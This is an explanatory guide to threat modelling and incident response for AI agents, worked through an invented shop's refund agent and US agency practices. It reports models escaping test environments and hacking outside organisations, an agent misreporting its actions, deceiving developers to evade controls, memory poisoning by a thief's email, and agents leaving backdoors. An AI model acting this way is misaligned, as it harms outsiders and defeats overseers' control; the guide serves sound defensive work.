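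The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky supplied the terms for this view in *Searching for Safety* (1988), a book about risk in general. He used "anticipation" to mean predicting dangers and preventing them before they do damage, and "resilience" to mean the capacity to cope with unexpected dangers once they appear and to recover from them. Wildavsky thought that governments relied too much on anticipation, which uses resources on dangers that never arrive and keeps people from learning by trial and error. He still favoured prevention where people can predict a danger well and have a safe remedy. Payments to a stranger's card are such a case for the refund agent's designers, because the danger is obvious and paying only to the original card has almost no downside. They have no such remedy for whatever an unusual series of emails might lead the agent to do next year.

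Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, apply a similar idea to AI policy in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Because experts disagree deeply about where AI is heading, Narayanan and Kapoor look for policies that would help under many different forecasts. Their main approach is resilience, which includes preparing before any harm occurs to limit the damage when it does. Their argument applies only partly to a single agent, because they are writing about whole societies, and a society can absorb a failure that would ruin one firm or customer.

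*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, a paper from six agencies, also partly supports preparing to respond. TinyFish, an AI company, quotes its advice to plan for unexpected behaviour by "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains", and interprets this as telling enterprises to design for recovery rather than correctness. That interpretation is one-sided, because the paper also recommends threat modelling and narrow access, and a team usually has to make an action reversible at the design stage.

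TechTarget's *It's time to update incident response for the AI era* reports a prediction by Gartner analyst Craig Porter that at least 80% of unauthorised AI transactions will result from breaches of a company's own policies, such as oversharing information or misguided AI behaviour, rather than from attacks. If this forecast is right, a team whose threat model covers only attackers will miss most of its incidents. Porter also says that reactive response no longer scales, because an AI system may have made thousands of decisions before anyone investigates. His advice therefore supports preparing a response before an incident happens.

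### Letting the public find the faults

One objection to learning from use is that it leaves the public to find the faults. If the refund agent emails a customer's address to a stranger, the shop learns something valuable, but the customer never agreed to help it learn and gains nothing from it.

AI developers reply with staged release, giving a system to a few users first and widening access as they learn. OpenAI did something similar with GPT-2, a language model that it feared people would use to produce fake text. It published the smallest version in February 2019 and the full model that November. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues explain in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) that the intervals gave people time to study each version's risks and benefits before a larger one came out. OpenAI argued more generally in *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) that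 developers cannot predict every way people will use or abuse a system, however much they test it, and so should release it gradually and learn from real use.

The invented shop could also release its refund agent in stages. For the first two weeks, the agent would only draft replies, which staff would check and send. It would then pay refunds of up to $20 for one in 20 customers. After each stage without a serious fault, the shop would raise the refund limit and include more customers. Staff could catch a bad draft before it hurt anyone, and a fault in the second stage would affect few people and lose little money.

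That is a good answer for common faults that the shop can put right, but a much weaker one for rare faults. With one customer in 20, the agent handles about five requests a day, so a fault that occurs once in 10,000 runs has only about a 3% chance of appearing in two months. Thieves may also ignore the agent until they can get enough money out of it, so a quiet first stage can reassure a team more than it should. Limiting the number of customers also doesn't reduce the harm to each person affected, since a leaked address is just as bad for one of 100 customers as for one of a million. A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, can't take back a version it has released, though it can delay the next one.

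Agents can also harm outsiders before release. CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all said their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations or websites that summer. The Mitiga co-founder writing in TechRadar counts roughly 30 disclosed cases of unauthorised actions at these four companies between July and October, and about half reached an outside party. Developers of highly capable agents therefore need a runbook before they start testing.

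### The ten US practices

That kind of developer is the main audience for *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA released on 16 October. Its ten practices, grouped under five stages, build on the general guidance for cybersecurity incidents in *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025). The examples in the last column come from the agencies' text and from summaries by National Law Review and The Vanguard USA.

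| Stage | Practice | Examples of what the agencies recommend |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls | Use infrastructure once and discard it; expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses frequently |
| Prepare | 2. Build organisational and personnel response readiness | Hold drills; give outsiders a way to report problems |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity | Watch the model, harness, host machine and network; plant decoys that reveal an agent outside its limits |
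| Detect | 4. Validate and secure monitors | Keep agents away from the logs; attack the monitors to test them |
| Respond | 5. Collect, retain and analyse evidence | Save the model and its environment as far as the investigation needs them |
| Respond | 6. Mitigate and shut down undesired activity | Shut down affected runs automatically; pause similar agents |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before resuming | Rebuild from copies known to be clean |
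| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties | Tell everyone whose systems the agent compromised, even if they were not its final target |
| Report | 9. Notify government | Meet legal duties first, then volunteer details of incidents and near misses |
| Report | 10. Share information publicly | Publish details as early as feasible, where appropriate |

All ten practices are voluntary, and some of the advice applies only to training and evaluation, which are the agencies' main concern. For example, after an incident during training, a developer should recover in a way that neither reinforces the behaviour nor makes it harder to detect next time. The invented shop rents access to its model, so it has no training to repair and no copy of the model to save. A law firm's article in National Law Review nevertheless predicts that the practices will become the benchmark for judging whether an organisation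 acted reasonably, which gives deployers a reason to know what they contain.

Deployers need guidance on what they can do themselves and what only the developer can do. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, treats the responsibilities of AI providers and consumers separately in *AI Incident Response* (2026). A shop that deploys an agent can revoke a payment key in seconds, but only the developer can examine the model. A deployer's runbook should therefore list whom to call at the developer and which records the developer has agreed to hand over.

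The Mitiga co-founder also points out that the layers the agencies want monitored do not include identity, meaning the tokens and accounts through which a deployed agent acts. The agencies do cover identity in part. They recommend revoking any credentials that an agent has accessed and, according to ExecutiveGov, cite a CISA-NIST report on protecting identity tokens. But responders can revoke only the credentials they know about. The co-founder's remedy, which suits small companies as well as large ones, is to give each agent its own short-lived credential and keep a list of every agent with its owner, its access and the model it runs on.

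### What counts as an incident, and how serious it is

A runbook should begin by defining an incident by what the person on duty can see. "The agent refunded an order that nobody returned" is more useful than a diagnosis such as "an attacker controls the agent", because a clerk can check it in two records. Porter says that organisations have no shared definition of an AI incident. The shop can avoid that problem by using the same first steps for attacks, malfunctions and departures from instructions, since nobody can tell them apart in the first few minutes.

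Severity levels then connect what people see to what they do. The invented shop might use three.

| Severity | Trigger | Response by the person on duty |
|---|---|---|
| Low | One wrong refund of up to $200 | Correct it, record it and leave the agent running |
| Medium | Refunds reach the $500 hourly cap, or staff find two wrong refunds in the ten they check each morning | Stop the agent's payments but let it draft replies |
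| High | Customer data reaches the wrong person, the agent acts outside its three tools, someone else uses its payment key, or its logs stop | Stop the agent completely and call the incident lead |

A leaked address is in the last row because nobody can undo the leak. Missing logs are there too, because staff who can't see what the agent is doing can't rule out something worse. The US agencies also want shutdown policies to cover monitors that fail or are tampered with, according to The Vanguard USA.

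### Choosing signals

The cap gives an early warning of a fast fault. Refunds normally total $200 an hour, so a fault that adds 60 wrong $50 refunds an hour brings the total to the $500 cap in about six minutes. A slower fault might never set off the alarm. Five wrong refunds an hour would bring the total to only $450, and the shop would lose $6,000 a day.

The morning check is meant to catch the slow fault. After a day of this fault, more than half of all refunds are wrong, and a random sample of ten will contain at least two wrong ones more than 99% of the time. A trigger of one wrong refund would be too sensitive, because the agent misjudges one request in 200 even in normal operation. The alarm would go off about every 20 days, and staff might start to ignore it. A trigger of two wrong refunds would cause a false alarm less than once every two years.

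Staff should take these signals from systems that the agent can't alter. The Mitiga co-founder advises treating an agent's account of its own actions as a claim, not as evidence. If the agent reports 4 refunds but the payment service has recorded 40, the shop should rely on the payment service's record.

CyberScoop reports that the agencies warn against relying only on other AI systems to watch an agent. Chris Painter, president of the AI evaluation group METR, told Congress that leading developers do almost exactly that because researchers have too much data to read. An organisation with 100 requests a day has little enough data for people to read, but it will still have to choose most of its signals to monitor by judgement. In three workshops and a literature review, NIST (2026) found repeated calls for more guidance on how to monitor AI systems in use.

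### Who may stop the agent

An alarm is of little use if nobody knows who is authorized to act on it. FedScoop's *Can government and industry prove they’re ready for a cyberattack?* describes an exercise in which a security team detects the use of compromised credentials, but the analyst doesn't know who can approve disabling the account, and the owner of the affected service wants to know more about how that would affect operations. The example comes from ordinary cybersecurity, but the delay may do more harm with an AI agent, because the agent can keep acting while people look for the right manager.

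Decision rights settle this in advance by stating in writing who may stop, isolate, restart or report on a system. Stopping the refund agent for an hour delays about four customers, so the shop should let anyone on duty stop it without asking. Restarting it puts money and data at risk again, so only the operations manager or a named deputy should approve a restart. The US agencies similarly want senior leadership to be satisfied with the risk before a run starts or resumes.

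Such a broad right to stop would be wrong for an agent that helps dispatch ambulances, because people could die if it were stopped unnecessarily. The containment decision tree that Saul recommends deals with this by having responders consider what they can isolate without breaking the service, and what harm could follow if they do nothing. Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) warns that teams that can't tell how far an AI incident extends may suspend far more than they need to. The middle level in the shop's table is meant to prevent this by stopping payments while customers still get replies.

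### Containing the agent

To contain an agent, responders have to act on the software and accounts around the model, because telling the model to stop is not enough. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* argues that even a convincing instruction does little while the agent can still use its tools. Responders should take all four of these steps even if the first appears to work.

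- Stop the run. An engineer ends the process in the harness, so the model takes no further steps. Other copies of the agent, scheduled jobs and any sub-agents may still be running.
- Revoke the credentials. The payment service, order database and email system then refuse every request made with them, including requests from a copy that nobody knew about or a thief with a stolen key.
- Block outbound access. The network refuses connections from the agent's server to outside addresses, which keeps code already running on it from sending data out.
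- Freeze queued actions. Requests that the agent made before it stopped can still take effect afterwards. The $500 cap makes this likely, because the payment service holds the excess refunds for staff, and an employee who clears the queue next morning could pay every one of them.

The best order for containment steps depends on the harm. For wrong payments, the shop should start at the payment service, where one switch blocks every route to its money. If customer data is leaking, it should block outgoing email first. ExecutiveGov reported that participants at NIST's workshop also favoured containment based on what an agent has permission to do.

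Stopping an agent halfway through a task can, for example, leave a refund paid but the order not marked as refunded. An employee who takes over the claim will then pay it again. The runbook should include a step in which staff compare the payment log with the open claims before they finish any by hand.

### Saving the evidence

Responders should suspend and copy the agent's server rather than delete it, because a rerun may not reproduce what happened. The shop needs the emails the agent read, its instructions and memory, the model version, and every tool request and reply. These records should be timestamped and stored where the agent can't change them. National Law Review also lists actions that controls rejected. These are easy to overlook because they had no effect, but a series of refused $201 payments shows that the agent was trying to exceed its limit before it found a way around it.

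Cases in TechRadar suggest that the shop should keep its logs for months. According to the Mitiga co-founder, Anthropic said that a false tip one of its models sent to Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach there, and Google took about four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model. A company that deletes its logs after 30 days would have had no logs from the incident left to examine in these cases. FedScoop's *Shared cyber services turn recent OMB memo into cyber advantage* explains that US federal agencies now have to keep security logs searchable for at least six months and retrievable for at least a year. That rule doesn't apply to the shop, but it is a sensible starting point.

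Keeping logs longer conflicts with privacy, because the refund agent's logs contain customers' names, addresses and complaints. National Law Review advises organisations to reconcile the demand for evidence with their privacy duties and deletion schedules before an incident. The shop could keep payment records and tool requests for a year but delete photos and email text sooner, unless they are needed for an investigation.

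Investigators may want a language model to help them read all this. The agencies want people to verify the key facts, and they want cross-checks by models from a different family than the model under investigation. A related model might well share the blind spot that caused the incident.

### Looking for similar agents

If one agent has failed, others may be failing in the same way. The agencies recommend investigating whether similar agents were involved in the incident and whether their controls have the same weakness.

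"Similar" should include agents that share files, tools or other parts, even if they run on different models. Suppose the invented shop has a second agent that answers questions about deliveries, uses a different model and reads the same file of shop policies. If someone has tampered with that file, both agents are affected. The list of agents that the Mitiga co-founder recommends would be more useful if it also recorded shared instructions, memory, files, tools and credentials. Responders could then find every agent that shares a suspect part and pause those that can do serious harm.

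### Why a restart may not remove the cause

Restarting an agent may not clear a fault, because the cause may lie outside both the model and the interrupted run. Staff under pressure will be tempted to try it anyway, since restarting software often works.

Suppose a thief emails the refund agent and persuades it to save a note in its long-term memory. According to the note, lamps from one warehouse always arrive broken, so customers don't need to send a photo. An engineer restarts the agent, the harness loads the same memory, and the agent pays the next false claim. The shop then switches to a newer model, which reads the same note and may well pay too. The original email may also still be in the inbox, where the agent can read it again.

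A replacement model also inherits its predecessor's tools and permissions. If the PocketOS agent did have blanket permission to delete data, a new model in its place would have it too, though it might be less likely to use it. A restart does help when the problem was only in the text of one run, such as a long conversation that confused the model.

Engineers have to check each part of the agent that survives a restart. They compare its instructions with the last approved version, look in its memory for entries that came from outsiders, and check its tools for new permissions or altered code. They also replace every credential the agent could reach and look for anything it may have left behind to regain access, such as a backdoor in code or a hidden channel to other agents. The agencies recommend rebuilding from verified copies.

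The backup has to be older than the damage, so another reason to keep evidence is to establish when the damage began. If the false note entered the refund agent's memory on 3 March, restoring a backup from 10 March will bring the note back.

### Conditions for restart

Before anyone restarts an agent, the agencies want proof that its monitors, logs, network limits, permission limits and shutdown mechanisms work. They also suggest replaying the incident to check that the strengthened controls would have caught it.

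For the refund agent, engineers should replay the recorded requests against a test copy of the payment service. Giving the model the original email again would prove little, because it might behave well the second time by luck.

The person who approves the restart should record the decision, the evidence for it and the remaining risk. If the team hasn't found the cause, the manager can leave the agent off, or let it return only to drafting replies, with a person approving every payment.

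### Notification and review

A notification list is much easier to write before an incident than during one. Porter wants legal, compliance and human resources staff, and the owners of the model and the business process, to have defined roles. The shop also needs contacts at the payment company and the model's developer, and someone who knows which incidents it must legally report and by when. It should notify customers first if they can still protect themselves, for instance against a thief who has seen their order details.

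The agencies also want organisations to have a channel for reports from outside, because a customer or another company may notice the harm before the organisation does. At the shop, a person must read these reports, and the refund agent must not answer them.

The review takes place once the harm has stopped, or after a near miss. It should establish when the first sign appeared, when someone noticed it, what delayed the response and which control failed or was missing. Each correction needs an owner, a date and a way to check that it has been made, which rules out "staff should be more careful".

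### The refund agent's runbook

The invented shop's runbook for wrong payments starts when the payment service alerts the person on duty that refunds have reached the hourly cap.

In the first ten minutes, the person on duty should:

1. Switch off the agent's permission to pay, without waiting for approval.
2. Compare the last five refunds with the returns records. If all five are correct, leave payments off and ask the operations manager whether to restore them.
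3. If any is wrong, stop the run, revoke the agent's credentials, block its outbound access and freeze all held refunds and unsent emails.
4. Note the time and call the incident lead, or the deputy if the lead doesn't answer.

In the first hour, the incident lead should:

1. Have an engineer copy the agent's server, memory, instructions and logs before anyone repairs anything.
2. List every refund since the last one known to be correct, and ask the payment company to stop any that it has not yet completed.
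3. Check whether customer data went to the wrong person. If so, raise the severity to high and call the privacy lead.
4. Pause the delivery agent if it shares a suspect file, tool or credential.
5. Hand waiting claims to staff, with a list of those that the agent left half finished.

In the first day, the team should:

1. Find the first wrong refund and what the agent had read before it.
2. Repair the memory, instructions, tools or data behind the fault, and issue new credentials.
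3. Replay the recorded requests against the repaired controls.
4. Tell affected customers and suppliers what happened, and make any report that the law requires.
5. Ask the operations manager to approve a restart in writing, limit the agent to drafts or leave it off.
6. Set a date for the review.

Suppose a fault begins at 6 p.m. and adds one wrong $50 refund a minute. The total reaches the cap at about 6:06, after about $300 in wrong refunds. If the person on duty switches off payments within the next ten minutes, the loss stays at about $300, because too few earlier refunds drop out of the 60-minute count in that time to make room for another $50. If nobody sees the alert until 8 a.m., the loss can still reach $7,000.

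Those ten minutes are a guess until the shop has tested them. Homeland Security Newswire recommends a stand-down drill, which checks that an agent ordered to stop has lost access to every system and is no longer doing anything. Organisations should repeat the drill with agents that work together, because testing one agent at a time can miss what a group can do. The shop could run both its agents in a test copy of its systems, introduce a fault and record the time from the first wrong refund to the last. After the stop, a tester should try the revoked payment key to check that the service refuses it. If the drill takes 40 minutes because only one employee can log in to the payment service, the shop can give a second employee access.

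## The case for joining the two, and how organisations do it

A third view is that a team should run threat modelling and incident response as one process, in which the results of each change the other. For example, the shop found by practising its response that it needed a second login for the payment service, which changes its design. The login is also another account a thief could steal, so someone has to add it to the threat model.

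Each practice supplies something the other lacks. Threat modellers can't show before launch that their measures will hold in use. Responders see what happens in use, but they have minutes to act, often on a system that someone else designed. Japan AISI assumes that incidents are inevitable and concludes that organisations should strengthen both the controls that prevent them and those that detect them and limit the damage.

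Revision 3 of NIST's incident response guidance (Nelson et al.) describes two practical links between threat modelling and incident response. Responders who know a system's protections can watch for signs that one has failed or that someone has bypassed it. A team that estimated its risks by a standard method can also compare those estimates with the actual harm later. The refund agent's designers expected one misjudged refund every other day. If staff find three a day, the designers may have underestimated other threats as well.

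### How NIST replaced the separate response cycle

Under Revision 2, a separate team worked through the four phases and passed on its lessons at the end. Nelson and colleagues think this was realistic in 2012, when incidents were relatively rare, narrow in scope and usually over within a day or two. They say that incidents now happen often, do far more damage and can take weeks or months to recover from. They give no figures, but long recoveries alone are a good reason to change the cycle, because a team that waits until recovery is complete to share its lessons may leave the same weakness open elsewhere for months.

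NIST SP 800-61 Revision 3, published in April 2025, spreads incident response over the six functions of the NIST Cybersecurity Framework, a general scheme for managing security risk.

| Function | What the organisation does | Old phase | Example with the invented refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | Sets strategy, policy and authority | Preparation | Writes down who may stop the agent |
| Identify | Works out its current risks | Preparation | Keeps the threat model up to date |
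| Protect | Puts safeguards in place | Preparation | Caps refunds at $500 an hour |
| Detect | Finds and analyses possible attacks | Detection and analysis | Checks ten refunds each morning |
| Respond | Acts on an incident | Containment, eradication and recovery | Revokes the payment key |
| Recover | Restores what the incident damaged | Containment, eradication and recovery | Rebuilds the agent's memory from a clean copy |

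The old fourth phase, post-incident activity, became a category called Improvement within the Identify function. It takes in lessons from all six functions at any time, so a clerk who spots a new kind of false claim can start a change without waiting for an incident. Nelson and colleagues still regard only the last three functions as incident response. The first three are broader work that also supports it.

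In principle, this joins the two practices, but the design side gets less attention. Nelson and colleagues list threat modelling only as a consideration, not a recommendation, so an organisation could follow every recommendation in the document without ever drawing a diagram of its system. They also left out detailed instructions for handling an incident, because methods change too quickly and vary too much between organisations. A team still has to write its own runbook, and the four old phases remain a convenient order for one. Nelson and colleagues allow this, telling organisations to use whichever model suits them best.

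NIST, NSA and CISA are firmer about agents in their October practices. They want developers to map the ways an agent could keep itself running or communicate without permission, which amounts to threat modelling. They also want a written policy that sets out responses to defined scenarios, and software that enforces it automatically. A threat model is the obvious source of those scenarios.

### From the threat model to the runbook

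A team can connect the two documents by giving each serious threat a preventive measure, a signal that shows when the measure has failed, a runbook entry and an owner. This makes gaps easy to see. If a threat has no signal, nobody will know when its preventive measure stops working. The person on duty will have to improvise when an alarm goes off if there is no runbook entry for it.

| | The refund agent pays a $600 claim in parts | The refund agent sends one customer's details to another |
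|---|---|---|
| Measure | The payment service adds up the refunds on each order and requires approval above $200 | The lookup tool returns only orders from the sender's verified account |
| Signal | The payment service holds a second request on the same order | The email system finds an order number that isn't the recipient's |
| Runbook entry | Switch off payments and check recent refunds | Block outgoing email, stop the agent and call the privacy lead |
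| Owner | Operations manager | Privacy lead |

Not every threat needs its own runbook. Nelson and colleagues say it is impossible to write detailed procedures for every situation, and suggest writing them for the most common incidents and any process people may need urgently.

### From incidents back to the threat model

After an incident or a near miss, the team should produce a corrected design assumption, a new threat entry and a test that replays the event. The assumption comes first because a false one can defeat several safeguards at once.

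Suppose a customer of the invented shop wants a refund on a $600 dining set. The warehouse sent the set in three parcels, and the order system gave each parcel its own order number. The agent requests $200 on each number. The payment service treats these as three different orders, so it doesn't require approval or raise the alarm. The shop happens to have already paid $350 in the last hour, so the $500 cap holds all three requests. The person on duty follows the runbook and finds the last five refunds correct, so the operations manager restores payments. That evening, a clerk clearing the held refunds notices that three are for the same customer and asks why.

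The shop has lost nothing, but the near miss shows that the designers were wrong to assume one purchase has one order number. The measure and its signal both relied on that assumption, so they failed together. The cap worked because it did not rely on it. A signal is therefore more useful if the mistake that defeats the measure does not also defeat the signal. The shop changes the payment service to add up refunds by the original card payment, sets an alarm for several claims from one customer in a day, and adds the divided claim to the threat model. It also updates the runbook, which had instructions for checking the refunds the agent had paid but not the ones the cap was holding.

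To test the repair, an engineer sends the three recorded requests to a copy of the payment service, with the hourly count set to zero. The repaired service should pay at most one of them. If the count started at $350 again, the cap would hold the requests and the test would pass even if the repair didn't work.

In the case of the leaked address, a customer emails a new address, and the refund agent saves it in its long-term memory. The next day, another customer asks where a parcel is going and gets the first customer's address in reply. The lookup tool works as intended, and the email system lets the address through because it checks for order numbers rather than addresses. The shop learns of the leak from the second customer. The person on duty blocks outgoing email, stops the agent and calls the privacy lead, and an engineer copies the memory before anyone clears it.

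The shop had wrongly assumed that the agent sees only one customer's data at a time. It gives each customer a separate memory, adds memory to the threat entry, and updates the email system to recognise addresses. To replay the leak, a tester writes as one customer, giving an invented address, and then as another. The tester checks both that the reply to the second customer omits the address and that the harness loads none of the first customer's notes.

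A false assumption of this kind lay behind incidents in 2026. In TechRadar, the Mitiga co-founder describes how a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an evaluation partner left test machines connected to the live internet. The models had been told they were in an offline simulation. Pairing the assumption that the machines were offline with an alert for any outside connection could have exposed the error at the first connection.

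The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) also lists updated threat models and playbooks among the results of an incident, and suggests using records of the incident in later training. The US agencies' warning about making bad behaviour harder to detect applies to developers who train on these records.

### What reopens the threat model

Some changes should send the team back to the threat model before anything goes wrong:

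- A new tool. If the refund agent can issue vouchers, it can give away money that the payment service never counts.
- A new permission. Raising the approval limit from $200 to $400 doubles what a persuasive customer can get from one purchase.
- A new data source. A courier's tracking messages bring in text that the shop does not control.
- A new model version. It may read the returns policy differently, so earlier trials are no longer a safe guide.
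- A near miss or incident, at the shop or at another company with a similar agent.

After each change, the team only needs to review the assumptions, threats and runbook steps that involve the changed part. The runbook is easy to forget. But once the agent can issue vouchers, switching off the payment service no longer stops every loss, so responders also need a way to switch off vouchers.

Someone also has to notice the change, so the shop can assign each trigger to the person who will hear of it first, such as the employee who manages the settings on the payment company's website. Nelson and colleagues recommend reviewing plans periodically and when a need for significant improvement appears. Reviewing on a fixed schedule, perhaps every three months, catches changes that people missed because they assumed someone else was watching for them.

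### Who decides to launch, stop and restart

The Coalition for Secure AI divides the work in an incident among an incident commander, an engineer, legal staff and communications staff. When a model is taken offline, the commander is accountable for the decision, and the engineer carries it out after consulting legal staff and telling communications staff. This suits a large company with all four people available, but the invented shop should keep its rule that anyone on duty may stop the refund agent. Nelson and colleagues expect leadership to decide on high-impact steps such as shutting down a critical service, which makes more sense for an agent that helps dispatch ambulances than for the refund agent.

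The decision to launch is slower and can involve more people. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the US agencies want a structured risk assessment before a training run, an evaluation or a deployment, though one assessment can cover several runs. For the refund agent, the finance director signs off on the possible loss and the privacy lead signs off on the customer data. The operations manager confirms that somebody has tried the runbook. An engineer then stops the agent while they watch.

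A restart is a second launch, after an incident has shown that something in the first approval was wrong. The restart form should therefore state which assumption failed and how the replay went. If the incident also showed that the shop could lose more than the finance director accepted, the operations manager should not restart the agent until the finance director has decided again.

### Practising together

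In a tabletop exercise, people talk through an invented incident and say what each would do. CISA has held two about AI. According to SecurityWeek's *CISA Conducts First AI Cyber Incident Response Exercise*, the first lasted four hours and simulated an attack involving an AI-enabled system. Participants looked for information they could share and worked out how companies and government should deal with each other. The second tested a draft playbook for such cooperation with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure, according to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. CISA also wanted to see how companies respond to a multi-stage AI incident and where their plans need work.

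In-Q-Tel's exercises are shorter and focus on decisions inside one organisation. Brennen (2026), in *AI Incident Response Guidebook*, describes a 60-minute role-play about a fictional AI system. In one scenario, a data scientist discovers bias in a tool for detecting faked video while officials are using it to judge a video with grave geopolitical consequences. The scenario involves no attacker, and participants must decide what to do with the tool before anyone knows how far its results can be trusted.

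Brennen says it can take weeks to find the cause of a failure in an AI system, and wants every system to launch with a short-term containment plan for that period. During those weeks, the refund agent could draft replies for staff to send. If a team can't think of a tolerable way to work without its agent for three weeks, the design has a problem.

Neither kind of exercise shows that an agent actually stops. In a tabletop, people can agree to revoke a key when nobody present knows how to do it, so a team also needs the stand-down drill. A tabletop is better at exposing disagreements about authority and at catching false assumptions while the people who made them are in the room. Nelson and colleagues recommend including suppliers. At the very least, the invented shop should call the number it has for the model's developer one evening to find out who answers.

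### Developers, deployers and outsiders

The exchange is harder to run when several organisations share an agent, because none of them can see or change the whole agent. The table shows the usual division when a deployer uses a developer's model. If the developer also hosts the agent, it controls much of the harness and holds the record of each run.

| Party | What it can change | Records it holds | Access it can revoke |
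|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model and its training | Records of the model's operation | Accounts on its own service and credentials under its control |
| Deployer | The agent's tools, limits and instructions | Logs from its payment, email, database and identity systems | The agent's credentials in those systems |
| Outsider whose systems the agent reaches | Its own defences | Logs of what the agent did there | Accounts and tokens that the agent used there |

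NIST addressed this problem in Internal Report 8621, its account of the May workshop, published on 2 November 2026. ExecutiveGov reports that model providers, resellers, cloud companies and other vendors may control the technical records and the means of repair. Participants wanted contracts to include audit rights, prompt notice of incidents and commitments to provide evidence. Many contracts may lack these terms. According to Legal 500's *When The Model Becomes The Crime Scene* (2026), an AI vendor's contract may not mention cooperation with a forensic investigation.

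Nelson and colleagues also recommend that the contract state what a provider may do on its customer's behalf, such as switching off a service immediately to contain an incident. A developer that serves thousands of companies may spot an attack before any of them does, but the shop won't want the developer to turn off the refund agent halfway through a batch of payments without telling anyone.

A small company can't negotiate terms with a large developer, but it can save every request and reply in its own harness and issue the agent's credentials itself. It could then stop the agent and reconstruct most of an incident without the developer's help, though it still couldn't find out why the model behaved as it did.

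Official help is some way off. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as future work. MeriTalk reports that NIST also plans to examine its guidance on logs and information sharing, set up a community of interest on AI incidents and convene a task group on monitoring and containing agents. NIST has set no deadlines. The scope is also undecided. In his workshop slides, Nelson asked which example incidents should motivate new guidance and what to tell organisations when only the attacker uses AI.

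Outside organisations have the least say. The Mitiga co-founder complains that the October practices neglect them, since none of those harmed in the recent incidents was training or evaluating an agent at the time. The complaint is only partly fair, because the agencies want developers to notify victims and take reports from them. National Law Review adds that developers should share timelines and transcripts with the victims' responders. But the practices include no guidance for victims, and they rely on the developer to contact them.

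The co-founder's advice fills some of that gap. A company should make itself easy for AI developers to reach and revoke any access that an agent gained to its systems. It should then search for anything the agent left behind, such as new apps or published packages, and report the event as an ordinary intrusion. Developers could help earlier by including outsiders in their threat models among those an escaped agent could harm, which would give them a reason to work out in advance whom to call.

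### What the law requires

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes information sharing, a continuous exchange among developers, researchers and governments, from incident reporting, a formal notice to an authority. Lawmakers have mostly regulated incident reporting, and three laws pair it with work before release.

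| Law and whom it covers | Before release or use | After an incident | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: providers of high-risk systems | Run a risk management process and test the system | Report serious incidents within 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for a serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment; 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers |
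| EU AI Act: developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Assess and reduce systemic risks | Report serious incidents without undue delay | 2 August 2025 |
| California's SB 53: developers of frontier models | Publish a transparency report; the largest developers also publish a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 1 January 2026 |
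| New York's RAISE Act: the largest frontier developers | Publish a safety framework | Report safety incidents within 72 hours of determining that one occurred | 1 January 2027 |

The EU's high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* reported in July that an amending law had moved them to the dates above. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the start date in New York.

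The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems come closest to the third view. Providers must continue managing risks for as long as the system is in use, and reassess them using data from its operation. A company that builds a recruitment agent on someone else's model and uses it under its own name can also count as a provider under the Act.

California's reporting duty is much narrower than the agencies' idea of a control incident. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. When a model deceives its developer to get round controls, the deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. If an agent broke into another company and copied its files without hurting anyone, the incident could easily fall outside both definitions.

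None of the three laws is likely to require much of the invented shop, since refunds are not on the EU's list of high-risk uses and the shop trains no models. Ordinary privacy law matters more. If the shop has EU customers and its agent leaks an address, the General Data Protection Regulation requires the shop to notify the regulator within 72 hours of learning of the leak, unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. It also requires an assessment before any use of personal data that is likely to pose a high risk.

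### Can a small team afford it?

A company with five employees has no incident commander and might reasonably see all this as paperwork for large companies. Nelson and colleagues partly agree. They intend their guidance for organisations of most sizes, but expect larger and more technology-dependent ones to gain more from a model built on continuous improvement.

Paying someone to work overnight costs far more than the written planning, however. For an agent with three tools, two people could probably write a useful page in a day and talk through one incident in an hour every few months. If the shop can't afford overnight cover, it can limit the refund agent to drafting replies after 6 p.m. and allow payments only when staff are at work. Customers who write in the evening then wait until morning, but the shop no longer risks $7,000 a night. A small team can often replace a response it can't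 afford with a tighter limit, but it will see that option only if it considers threat modelling and incident response together.

This page for the invented refund agent includes the changes the shop made after its near miss and its leak.

| Heading | Entry |
|---|---|
| Task and limits | Pays refunds that the returns policy allows, from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m., up to $200 a purchase without approval and $500 an hour in total |
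| Worst outcomes | Many wrong refunds; a customer's details in a stranger's inbox; a stolen payment key |
| Assumptions | Every refund goes through the payment service; each customer has a separate memory; only the agent uses its key |
| Signals | Refunds reach the cap; two wrong refunds in the morning check; several claims from one customer in a day; an email contains another customer's details; logs stop |
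| Stop | Anyone on duty switches off payments and outgoing email, then revokes the agent's credentials |
| Save | Copy the memory, instructions and logs before repairing anything |
| Call | Incident lead or deputy; privacy lead for customer data; payment company; model's developer |
| Meanwhile | Staff answer claims by hand, or the agent drafts and staff send |
| Restart | Operations manager, after a replay; finance director as well if the possible loss has grown |
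| Reopen this page | New tool, permission, data source or model version; any incident or near miss; otherwise every three months |
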